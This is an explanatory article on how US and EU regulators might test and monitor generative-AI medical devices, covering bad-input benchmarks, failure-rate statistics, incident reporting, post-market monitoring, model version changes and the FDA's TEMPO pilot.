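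A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct. If a device gives a dangerous answer to a particular question in 10% of runs, a tester who asks once has a 90% chance of missing it. The tester would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.05.

Testers can also reword a question to include a false premise. A tester might show the device a clear chest X-ray and ask "Is there pneumonia?", then ask "How severe is the pneumonia?" about the same image. A robust device would report no pneumonia both times. The tester needs to know the correct answer to both questions, because a model can give the same wrong answer each time.

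#### Who writes and marks the exam

The FDA's principles call for methods and pass marks set in advance, and for judges independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. The judge could be another language model if it met the same conditions. Innolitics, which has promoted this idea since 2024 and sells related services, suggests having people mark 1,000 reports, then training a model on those marked reports to mark the remaining 9,000. That would save a lot of money, but Allaf and Ozcan's results suggest that the judge might miss the same things the device misses. A regulator could reasonably require people to mark all the answers to bad inputs, since there would be fewer of them.

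Questions and answers from public tests may leak into a model's training data. The law firm WSGR reports that the FDA asked whether independent organisations could keep test sets secret and conduct parts of the assessment. Secrecy seems especially important for bad inputs, because Ahmed and colleagues found that a model may learn to decline only the kinds it trained on. If the FDA published its list of bad inputs, companies might train their devices on that list and little else. It could instead publish only some of the categories and keep the examples secret.

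### What a clean result proves

Suppose a device gets through 3,000 test inputs without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p and the inputs are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean run 5% of the time is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If a device passes all n tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, a shortcut known as the *rule of three*. A company that runs 3,000 tests without a failure can therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but the device could still fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the company would need about three million tests without a failure. A single failure in the original 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

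The result depends heavily on which 3,000 inputs the company uses. If 1% of inputs in practice are bad, a representative sample of 3,000 contains about 30 bad ones. A clean run on those 30 can't rule out that the device mishandles 9.5% of bad inputs. The table compares three clean runs, all assuming that 1% of real inputs are bad.

| Clean run on | Failure rate it can't rule out | Possible failures in a million uses |
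| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 representative inputs | 0.1% of all inputs | 1,000 |
| 3,000 versions of the same 100 questions | About 3% of all inputs | 30,000 |
| 3,000 bad inputs | 0.1% of bad inputs | 10, plus any on good inputs |

In the worst case, shown in the second row, the device treats all 30 versions of a question alike, so the company has effectively tested it only 100 times. The third row shows why a regulator should ask for a separate, large set of bad inputs. With the same number of tests, the company learns a hundred times more about the failures they cause.

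These figures apply only if real inputs resemble the test set. If 0.5% of real inputs are of a kind nobody included in the tests, and the device fails on half of them, that is 2,500 failures in a million uses, even though the company honestly reported a bound of 1,000. More tests of the same kinds wouldn't reveal the problem.

The calculation also doesn't justify leaving generative devices unregulated, because the same bound applies to the narrow pneumonia program. That program's maker has better reason to think its test films resemble the films it will receive in use, and can screen out many that don't.

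### From benchmark to clinic

Since benchmarks may not predict performance in practice, the FDA would add *clinical confirmation*. The table lists five forms this could take, roughly in order of rigour and of patients' exposure to the device. The last column is an estimate of what each could reveal about bad inputs.

| Form | What happens | Bad inputs it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrospective evaluation | The company runs the device on real inputs from past patients | Poor films, if the archive kept them |
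| Shadow deployment | The device runs in a live clinic, but its outputs don't affect care | Blank and misfiled films, as they arrive |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors talk to the device | Incomplete or false histories, if the script has them |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge real cases | Plausible reports that the film doesn't support |
| Prospective study | The company follows new patients under a set plan | How people respond to errors and refusals |

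Not every device would need a prospective study. For the pneumonia device, shadow deployment would probably yield the most useful evidence for the effort, because the hospital sends its usual films and testers don't have to predict the invalid inputs. If the hospital sends 10,000 films in a month, 100 of them are invalid, and the device handles all 100 correctly, that would rule out a failure rate on invalid films above about 3%, which is a loose bound but one based on real films.

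Shadow deployment works less well for a chatbot, because a doctor who never sees the answers can't ask follow-up questions. The company would learn how the device handles opening questions but not how a conversation drifts after them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment gives reliable enough evidence.

Conversation also makes benchmarks harder to reuse. A company can test every version of its image-reading software on the same set of films. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* explains that a new version of a chatbot may answer differently, which changes what the user says next, so the company may have to collect new conversations. The FDA suggests that simulated patients could help, and has asked how to account for the differences between synthetic and real data. Like other invented tests, a simulated patient is limited to the mistakes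 that its designers anticipated or its model can generate.

#### How good is good enough?

When no single answer is correct, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice", according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The comparison could also involve a clinician working with the device, or what patients would get without it, which may be a long wait for a specialist.

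Requiring a device to match the median clinician on bad inputs is more demanding than it sounds. Almost no radiologist would describe pneumonia on a black image, so a device that did so even once in a hundred times would be worse than the median. The standard would be looser for underexposed films, because radiologists do make mistakes on them. That seems right, as long as testers report results for black and underexposed images separately.

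Regulators could excuse many more errors if they compared the device with no care at all. A device that helps most patients who would otherwise see nobody may do good on balance, even if it sometimes answers a question it should have declined. But that doesn't justify letting it report on a missing film, since those patients would lose nothing if it refused.

Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which manufacturers already do. Manufacturers normally derive their pass marks from a written specification of what the device should do, but she finds that the FDA doesn't explain how to write one for a device whose outputs vary and which may keep changing. Some requirements for bad inputs are fairly easy to write, such as that the device must never describe an image it hasn't received. It is much harder to specify what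 the device should do with a film that is slightly too dark.

### Examining a model like a doctor

The FDA calls its approach *competency-based* and says it was inspired "at a high level" by how clinicians train and qualify. According to Innolitics, the agency cites Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026), Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026), and Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025). In the FDA's summary, two recent studies found that generative AI is too broad, adaptive and opaque to evaluate effectively under current device rules. They proposed a system modelled on medical training, with licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

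The argument behind the analogy runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can test a doctor on every case that she may meet in her career.
2. An exam therefore tests her on a sample of cases, as a measure of her general competence.
3. That competence carries over to cases that weren't in the exam.
4. Supervised practice and later checks catch much of what the exam missed.
5. Society accepts this system for doctors, so it could accept a similar one for devices that do similar work.

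The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which for bad inputs is much safer to assume of doctors than of models. Someone who can recognise pneumonia on a chest film will also recognise that a knee isn't a chest and that a black screen shows nothing. Examiners don't ask about these things because every candidate learned them long before medical school.

A model may have medical knowledge but lack ordinary competence. GPT-5.1, for example, answered many medical image questions correctly without the images, which a human candidate could hardly do without having seen the answers. Good performance on normal questions also doesn't show that a model will decline an impossible one. An exam designed to distinguish good doctors from bad ones therefore leaves out the questions that a model might fail.

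Defenders of the analogy can reasonably reply that human competence doesn't carry over perfectly either, and that doctors can also be overconfident outside their specialty. Examiners can add questions that would be silly to ask a human candidate, and the FDA's safety and robustness elements already go beyond an ordinary medical exam. The proposal also includes confirmation in practice and later checks, so it doesn't rely on the exam alone. Testing every input is impossible, so anyone who rejects sampling has to propose another method.

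Exams can work, but only if they include unusual inputs. The analogy with human exams doesn't help regulators choose those inputs, because human exams have never needed them. Regulators would have to get them from experiments on models and from records of real failures.

Doctors also differ from models in how their mistakes are distributed. If a doctor and a device both fail on 0.1% of cases, a patient faces the same risk with either. But another doctor, with different training and experience, may well catch the first one's mistake. Every copy of the device has the same blind spot, so a second opinion from the same product in another hospital is unlikely to catch the mistake. A developer can also replace the model behind a device overnight, whereas a doctor doesn't change that suddenly. The FDA suggests repeating the benchmarks after such a replacement.

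The U.S. Chamber of Commerce dislikes the word "competency" because it implies a general, human-like ability. It wants companies to test each of a device's tasks, such as gathering information from the patient or recognising when to escalate, and to state where the device is unreliable. This would keep a company from presenting an exam score as proof that its device is as good as a doctor. But a list of tasks describes what the device should do with suitable inputs. Task-by-task testing could overlook bad inputs as easily as an exam for doctors would, unless the list includes a task such as "decline when the film is missing".

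### A confidential file on the model

According to the FDA's minutes, its outside advisers in 2024 wanted companies to submit error rates, uncertainty estimates and stress-test results. They noted that this may be difficult for a company that uses someone else's model.

The August paper suggests a voluntary *Foundation Model Device Master File*. The model's developer would send confidential information directly to the FDA, and with the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to it in a submission. The agency does something similar for drugs. As the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc explains in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), a company that makes gel capsules may not want to tell drug companies what is in them, but the FDA needs to know before it approves a drug that uses them.

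According to Hall Render, the file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known limitations and failure modes, its results on healthcare tests, its safety guardrails and the developer's commitments about updates. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective.

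The file would be less useful for many bad inputs, because anyone with access to the model can test them, for example by sending it a black image. It would be more useful where outsiders can't run the test. Information about the training data could show whether it included a benchmark's questions or any children's films. If the model's developer committed to announcing updates, the device maker would know when to repeat its tests.

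The device maker has to write the risk file and design the input gate, but it can't see the model developer's master file, which goes to the FDA in confidence. A reviewer might know that a model tends to invent findings when an image fails to load, while the device maker does not. The reviewer could ask the device maker to test missing images without explaining why, though a direct warning would be better. Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the supplier would have to agree to give the device maker the information it needs. If the FDA adopts master files, it could encourage developers to share the sections on failure modes and updates with device makers and keep only trade secrets confidential.

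Developers may also see little reason to take part, and the FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose". Writing the file takes work and draws a regulator's attention to the model's faults, while most of the benefit goes to the device makers. For a company that sells a model to every industry, medical devices may be a small market. Innolitics hopes that developers will compete for medical customers by publishing what the FDA needs. That could work if several models were equally good and device makers could switch easily. The FDA could create a stronger incentive by asking for more testing when a device's model has no file, since device makers would then press their suppliers for one. The agency would have to do this carefully to avoid favouring the largest developers, which can most easily afford the paperwork.

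### What the commenters wanted

More than 500 comments offered a wide variety of advice, according to *GenAI*, a RAPS news report. Reuter reported that the commenters included patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that would protect patients and still support responsible innovation. There is more dispute about who should do the work. Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) describes their lobbying. The American Hospital Association sent its own recommendations on the last day for comments (AHA News, 2026, *AHA details recommendations to FDA*).

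The providers are right that manufacturers should do the testing before sale, because a hospital can't run 3,000 bad inputs through every product it buys and a doctor can't examine a model that she rents by the month. But the hospital controls which films reach the device, how staff label them and whether any are lost in the archive on the way. If the manufacturer had all the responsibility, the hospital would have less reason to fix a connection that keeps producing black images. Patients would be safest if the manufacturer tested for blank images and the hospital also worked to prevent them.

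The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted the FDA to develop its test standards with companies and standards bodies. Industry and doctors had already disagreed after the FDA's 2024 advisory meeting. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported that the device makers' association AdvaMed thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology thought the agency needed to update its pathways. Both could be right about premarket testing. Lenz thinks the FDA's ideas for it fit within existing processes, so the agency could ask for tests of blank and mismatched images without a new law, but it would still have to decide to do so.

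ATA Action, a telemedicine group, also favoured holding manufacturers accountable and asked for federal and state *sandboxes* (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). In a sandbox, companies try out products under a regulator's supervision before the rules are settled. The UK's device regulator already runs one for medical AI, called the AI Airlock. In January 2025, South Korea took the more conventional route of issuing a guideline on approving generative AI devices.

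With a guideline, every company knows in advance what it has to show, so guidelines work better for things regulators already know they want to test, such as how a device responds to a missing film. In a sandbox, testers who discover a new way to make a device fail can investigate it the same week. But only a few companies can take part at a time, so the regulator would have to turn what it learns into tests that all other companies must pass.

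## What happens when an input failure appears after sale?

Tests before sale can only include the bad inputs somebody thought of, so some failures will first appear in hospitals. Device law relies mainly on people to report them. That works reasonably well for an infusion pump that stops, but a wrong sentence in a fluent report leaves much less evidence.

### One missed pneumonia in two reporting systems

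Suppose a portable X-ray machine in an emergency department produces a film too dark to interpret. The pneumonia program, now built on a foundation model, should abstain, but it reports that the lungs are clear. A busy doctor reads the report, glances at the film and sends the patient home. Two days later the patient returns with sepsis and needs intensive care.

In the United States, 21 CFR Part 803 sets the reporting duties. In Europe, Article 2 of the MDR defines an incident, and Article 87 requires manufacturers to report serious incidents.

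| | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the manufacturer must report | Deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recurred | Incidents that directly or indirectly led, or might have led, to death or a serious deterioration in health |
| Usual deadline | 30 calendar days | 15 days, or 10 after a death or an unexpected serious deterioration |
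| What the hospital must report | Deaths, to the FDA and the manufacturer; serious injuries, normally to the manufacturer | Depends on national law |

Both systems cover the case of the patient with sepsis, because a missed diagnosis can contribute to an injury. The manufacturer's US reporting duty applies even if the doctor should have looked at the film, because Part 803 counts user error among the ways a device can contribute to harm.

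Suppose a radiologist reads the film an hour later and calls the patient back in time. Part 803 doesn't require the hospital to report this near miss. If the manufacturer hears of it, it has to decide whether the program malfunctioned, which means failing to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If the specifications require the program to reject unreadable films, it plainly malfunctioned. If they require only that it detect 90% of pneumonias, the company could argue that this was one of the expected misses. Specifying how a device handles bad inputs therefore makes more of its failures reportable, which gives companies an incentive to leave the specification vague.

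The European definition covers near misses more readily because it includes events that might have led to harm. It is less clear whether it covers a technician mistakenly sending a knee film to the program. Article 2 expressly mentions use error only where it results from the device's ergonomic features, so the manufacturer may argue that the hospital was at fault unless a confusing menu caused the mistake. Article 88 also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents, but they can detect a rise only if they count those incidents.

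### Why nobody may notice

For the manufacturer to learn of the unreadable film, somebody has to look at it again after the patient gets sicker, blame the software as well as the doctor, and then file a report. In the invented risk file for black images, the program without an input gate missed 9 pneumonia cases per million studies. Suppose a third of those patients become seriously ill. Somebody reopens the film in half of those cases, traces the mistake to the program in half of the remainder, and reports one in five of what is left:

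9 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 0.15

That is one report for every 60 missed cases, or one in nearly seven million studies. The real proportions are unknown, but with any plausible ones, a lack of reports is weak evidence that a device handles bad inputs safely.

The evidence may also be misleading. If a network fault blacked out the image before it reached the program, the copy in the hospital's archive is still intact. A radiologist who opens it will see an obvious pneumonia beside a report of clear lungs, and will probably conclude that the program is bad at detecting pneumonia. Only a record of the image the program received would show otherwise. To reproduce a foundation model's error, the manufacturer would also need the prompt and the model version, and even then the model might give a different answer.

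Over-refusal is even harder to find in incident reports. A program that rejects too many films from one clinic causes delays and extra work, and staff are more likely to stop using it than to report the problem.

### What the records contain

The FDA's public database of adverse event reports, MAUDE, contains few reports about AI devices. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) searched for reports on 823 devices that the agency had authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found 943, nearly all about a handful of products. Most of the devices therefore had no reports, which could mean that they were safe, that few hospitals used them, or that nobody noticed when they failed.

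Babic and colleagues argue that the reporting system is poorly suited to AI because it wasn't built to capture problems such as a change in the patients or images a device receives. A reporter can record that the device gave an incorrect result, but the same description applies whether the input was a black image, a child's film, or a good adult film that the device simply got wrong.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. In a software recall, the hospital often keeps the product and receives a correction or update. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors (109 recalls) and delayed or lost function (44). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

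Some of those 109 recalls may have involved unsuitable inputs, but the category doesn't separate them from other errors. So nobody can calculate from these counts how often an AI device has harmed a patient by answering when it should have abstained. The FDA could make future reports more useful by also asking whether the input was within the device's label and whether a person could have read it. Many reporters wouldn't know the answers, but a manufacturer with a copy of the input would.

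### Watching inputs and outputs

A manufacturer can monitor the device directly instead of waiting for complaints. In September 2025, the FDA requested public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including what should trigger a response. According to Medical Device Network, the agency noted that companies evaluate many of these devices mainly with retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict behaviour in a changing environment.

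For the pneumonia program, a useful log would contain the image as received, the input gate's decision, the request, the model version, the report, and the radiologist's final opinion. Each part can reveal something different:

- A jump in the share of rejected films might mean that a machine is faulty or that the gate dislikes a new one.
- A fall in that share might mean that the gate has stopped working, or that the staff have improved.
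- A growing gap between the program's reports and the radiologists' suggests that the reports are getting worse.

The comparison with radiologists is the most informative because the other two show only that something has changed. It also takes the most work, and it loses value if radiologists have started to copy the program's conclusions.

According to Crowell, the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper described three possible parts of a monitoring programme. The manufacturer would periodically rerun its benchmarks and compare the results with thresholds set in advance, have clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watch for drift in the incoming data or the model.

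A small random sample is a poor way to find rare input failures. Suppose a hospital sends 10,000 films a month, of which 100 are invalid, and the program mishandles five of those. If clinicians review 200 films at random each month, they have about a 10% chance of seeing even one of that month's five failures. They would need about two and a half years to have a 95% chance of finding one. They would do better to concentrate on films that the gate almost rejected and cases where the program and the radiologist disagreed.

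Nobody has settled who should do this monitoring. In its reply to the FDA's 2025 request, the American Hospital Association supported risk-based monitoring and pointed out that small and rural hospitals often lack the staff to evaluate AI themselves. This shortage helps explain why provider groups now want developers to be responsible for generative devices.

Monitoring is a burden for both manufacturers and hospitals. At the Eindhoven hospital, radiotherapy charts for one kind of software raised about four alarms a week for staff to investigate. A manufacturer can spread the cost of analysis over all its customers and can detect a fault that appears only once at each of 50 hospitals, but it isn't on site to find out why one hospital's films suddenly went dark. It makes sense for the manufacturer to pay for logging and analysis, and for the hospital to investigate its own machines and network.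 Europe's AI Act partly follows this pattern. Once its high-risk rules apply to devices, a hospital would have to monitor the system according to the instructions and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

### When the vendor changes the model

A device can also start mishandling inputs because its model has changed. A new version may be more accurate on good films but worse at declining bad ones. This happened in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, where further training on valid images alone made a model answer nearly every bad input. A vendor that improves its model for other customers could unintentionally cause the same problem in the pneumonia program.

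US law lets a manufacturer get approval for some changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's guidance on these plans asks for three things:

1. a description of the planned changes;
2. a protocol for making and testing each change;
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the risks will be controlled.

The maker of the pneumonia program could plan to adopt newer versions of its model, provided that the finished device still rejected at least 99.9% of black images and 98% of knee films, and no more than 2% of good adult films. If a new version passed, the company could release it without a new submission; otherwise, it would have to keep the old version or fix the problem. The plan couldn't cover a new intended use. Crowell advises companies to start planning during product design, because the plan has to be part of the original marketing submission.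 Pennic reports that the telemedicine group ATA Action supports these plans for generative devices.

The plan works well when the manufacturer decides what to change and when, but with a rented model, the vendor may make those decisions. The FDA's August paper raises this problem, and Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate *version pinning*, which keeps the device on one version of the model until its maker chooses to switch. Pinning gives the company time to test a new version, but vendors eventually retire old ones. The company then has to switch by the vendor's deadline, whether or not the new version has passed its tests.

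Repeated testing checks the vendor as well as the device. In October 2024, Innolitics published a document asking the FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to detect that a cloud vendor had changed a model without notice. A nightly test on bad inputs can be very sensitive. Suppose the company keeps 1,000 bad inputs and the current version mishandles 2% of them, or about 20 a night. If an update raises the rate to 5%, failures would rise to about 50. An alarm set at 35 would almost certainly sound on the first night, and would rarely sound by chance. In the hospital with 100 invalid films a month, the same update would cause only about three more failures that month, which staff could easily miss.

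A nightly test finds only the kinds of failure in its collection, so the company should add every new kind that hospitals report. Nightly testing also doesn't settle what the quality rules require. Lenz points out that those rules call for verification after release when a manufacturer changes the design, but a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change. She thinks the FDA may need to update the rules.

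Good controls outside the model can reduce the effect of an update. The company Limbic tested four foundation models for its therapy software, each alone and inside Limbic's own layer of input and output checks. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) reports that the models varied in quality when used alone but gave similar results inside the layer. Limbic measured the quality of therapy, not abstention, so the same may not hold for bad inputs. A model swap should still not affect an input gate that runs before the model, but an instruction to abstain may work quite differently in the next version.

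### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that, in the August paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks at authorisation if strong monitoring, re-evaluation and change control followed.

Innolitics argues most forcefully for doing less testing before sale and more monitoring after it. A study before sale measures one version of the model on one group of patients, months before launch, and the model may be out of date by the time the device reaches hospitals. A small company also has to pay for the study before it has any revenue. Monitoring covers the patients and inputs that the device actually receives, for as long as it is in use. Innolitics has suggested putting 90% of the effort after sale and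 10% before, and believes that the FDA would get more evidence while companies spent less. It sells help with both kinds of work, and has been lobbying for this change since the FDA's advisory meeting in November 2024.

The argument is strong for inputs that nobody could have predicted. No study before sale would include the odd questions that doctors start asking after using a chatbot for six months.

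The case for relying on monitoring after sale is much weaker for failures that leave no trace. Monitoring can replace earlier evidence only if it finds failures before they hurt many people, and if a model writes a confident report on an unreadable film, people may never notice the error. Patients also bear the risk while the company learns. Once a device is earning money and hospitals depend on it, its maker has less reason to look hard for faults, and withdrawing the device will be harder for the FDA than refusing it would have been.

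Lenz doubts that the FDA would make the trade. Its guidance on benefits and risks already says that data collected after sale can sometimes fill gaps in the evidence, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to authorise devices on that basis. She also thinks some monitoring ideas may need new legal authority. Under section 522 of the device statute, the FDA can already order surveillance of certain devices, such as those whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. It has also begun to include monitoring in the special controls for some new device types. Innolitics expects this to become routine but doesn't know how the agency will enforce it.

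A recent FDA decision supports Lenz's view. Harrison.ai petitioned the agency to exempt AI devices in six categories from part of premarket review if their maker already had clearance for a similar device. Aguilar (2026) reported in April that the FDA had rejected the petition, despite the administration's instructions to remove barriers for medical AI companies.

The FDA could let monitoring after sale replace testing before sale for some inputs but not others. A company can test black images, missing files and mismatched films in an afternoon, so there is no good reason to leave those until after sale. The FDA could accept more uncertainty about unusual conversations, because testing them is expensive and the company can review the transcripts later. It would need a way to act if the company didn't do the monitoring. The simplest would be an authorisation that lapses unless the company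 submits its results, although that might well require a new law.

### A pilot that starts before authorisation

The FDA is already trying a small-scale trade of looser enforcement for patient data. *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a notice published in December 2025, invites makers of certain unauthorised devices to ask the agency not to enforce some requirements, including premarket authorisation. In exchange, the companies collect data on real patients, share it with the FDA and use it to apply for authorisation later.

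According to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a company in the pilot can offer its device only within ACCESS, a Medicare payment scheme that rewards providers for improving the health of people with chronic conditions. A clinician must supervise the treatment, and the FDA considers whether the device could pose a serious risk to patients. The agency plans to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas: early heart and metabolic risk; established heart, kidney and metabolic disease; chronic muscle and joint pain; and depression or anxiety.

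The first participant was Dexcom, which FDA (2026) announced on 22 July. By late August there were four, as MedTech Dive reported.

| Company | What the device does | Limits on patients or inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dexcom | Gives guidance and "AI insights" from glucose data | No contraindications listed |
| Cadence | Helps clinicians start and adjust blood pressure drugs | Fixed eligibility criteria and safety checks |
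| Limbic | Delivers talking therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent | Not for patients with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or dementia, among others |
| SonderMind | Offers an app to use alongside therapy or medication | Not for people with suicidality, mania, psychosis or PTSD |

Cadence's limits are the clearest, and its input gate is part of its intended use. The FDA's description of that use, quoted in Innolitics' *Cadence Enters TEMPO*, covers treatment only when "predefined eligibility criteria and deterministic safety checks are satisfied".

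Limbic's device, Unpacked, is a harder case because patients can say anything to it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, the company's clinicians review the 20-minute sessions, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over. Software also screens what each patient says before it reaches the language model, and sends patients at risk to a person. These checks matter because a patient who fits the device's label in the first week may have suicidal thoughts by the fourth.

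Limbic's published study gives the screening model for suicidal thoughts and risk to others an F1 score of 0.69. The F1 score combines *recall*, the share of risky messages the model catches, with *precision*, the share of its warnings that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall are equal, an F1 score of 0.69 means that the model misses 31% of risky messages. With the same score, a model could instead catch 90% of them, but only 56% of its warnings would be correct. The difference matters greatly to a patient in danger, and the score alone doesn't show which case applies. Clinicians may still catch what the software misses, and the version in the pilot may be better.

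The study's main experiment provides little evidence about such patients, because none of its 227 volunteers had reported being at risk of harming themselves. Each had one session with a human therapist, a plain language model or a model inside Limbic's software. Clinicians who didn't know which was which rated the Limbic sessions highest. Limbic also used an AI evaluator to score nearly 20,000 conversations from its existing products, and clinicians independently scored 128 of them. People couldn't monitor that many conversations alone, but the evaluator scored the quality of therapy, not whether the software had recognised someone it shouldn't treat.

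FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for their uses in the pilot. Innolitics nevertheless infers from Limbic's selection that the FDA found enough clinical evidence to put Unpacked on the market. The pilot is consistent with the health department's statement in September that the FDA had authorised no generative AI device, because the participating devices are on the market without authorisation.

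The FDA suggests that participants report adverse events, new risks and their progress regularly, such as every six months. It could also ask them to count the patients who fell outside the label after treatment began, and to report how many of these the software recognised and how many a clinician found first. Companies that log every session and have clinicians review it could produce those figures far more easily than a hospital could reconstruct what happened to one dark X-ray.
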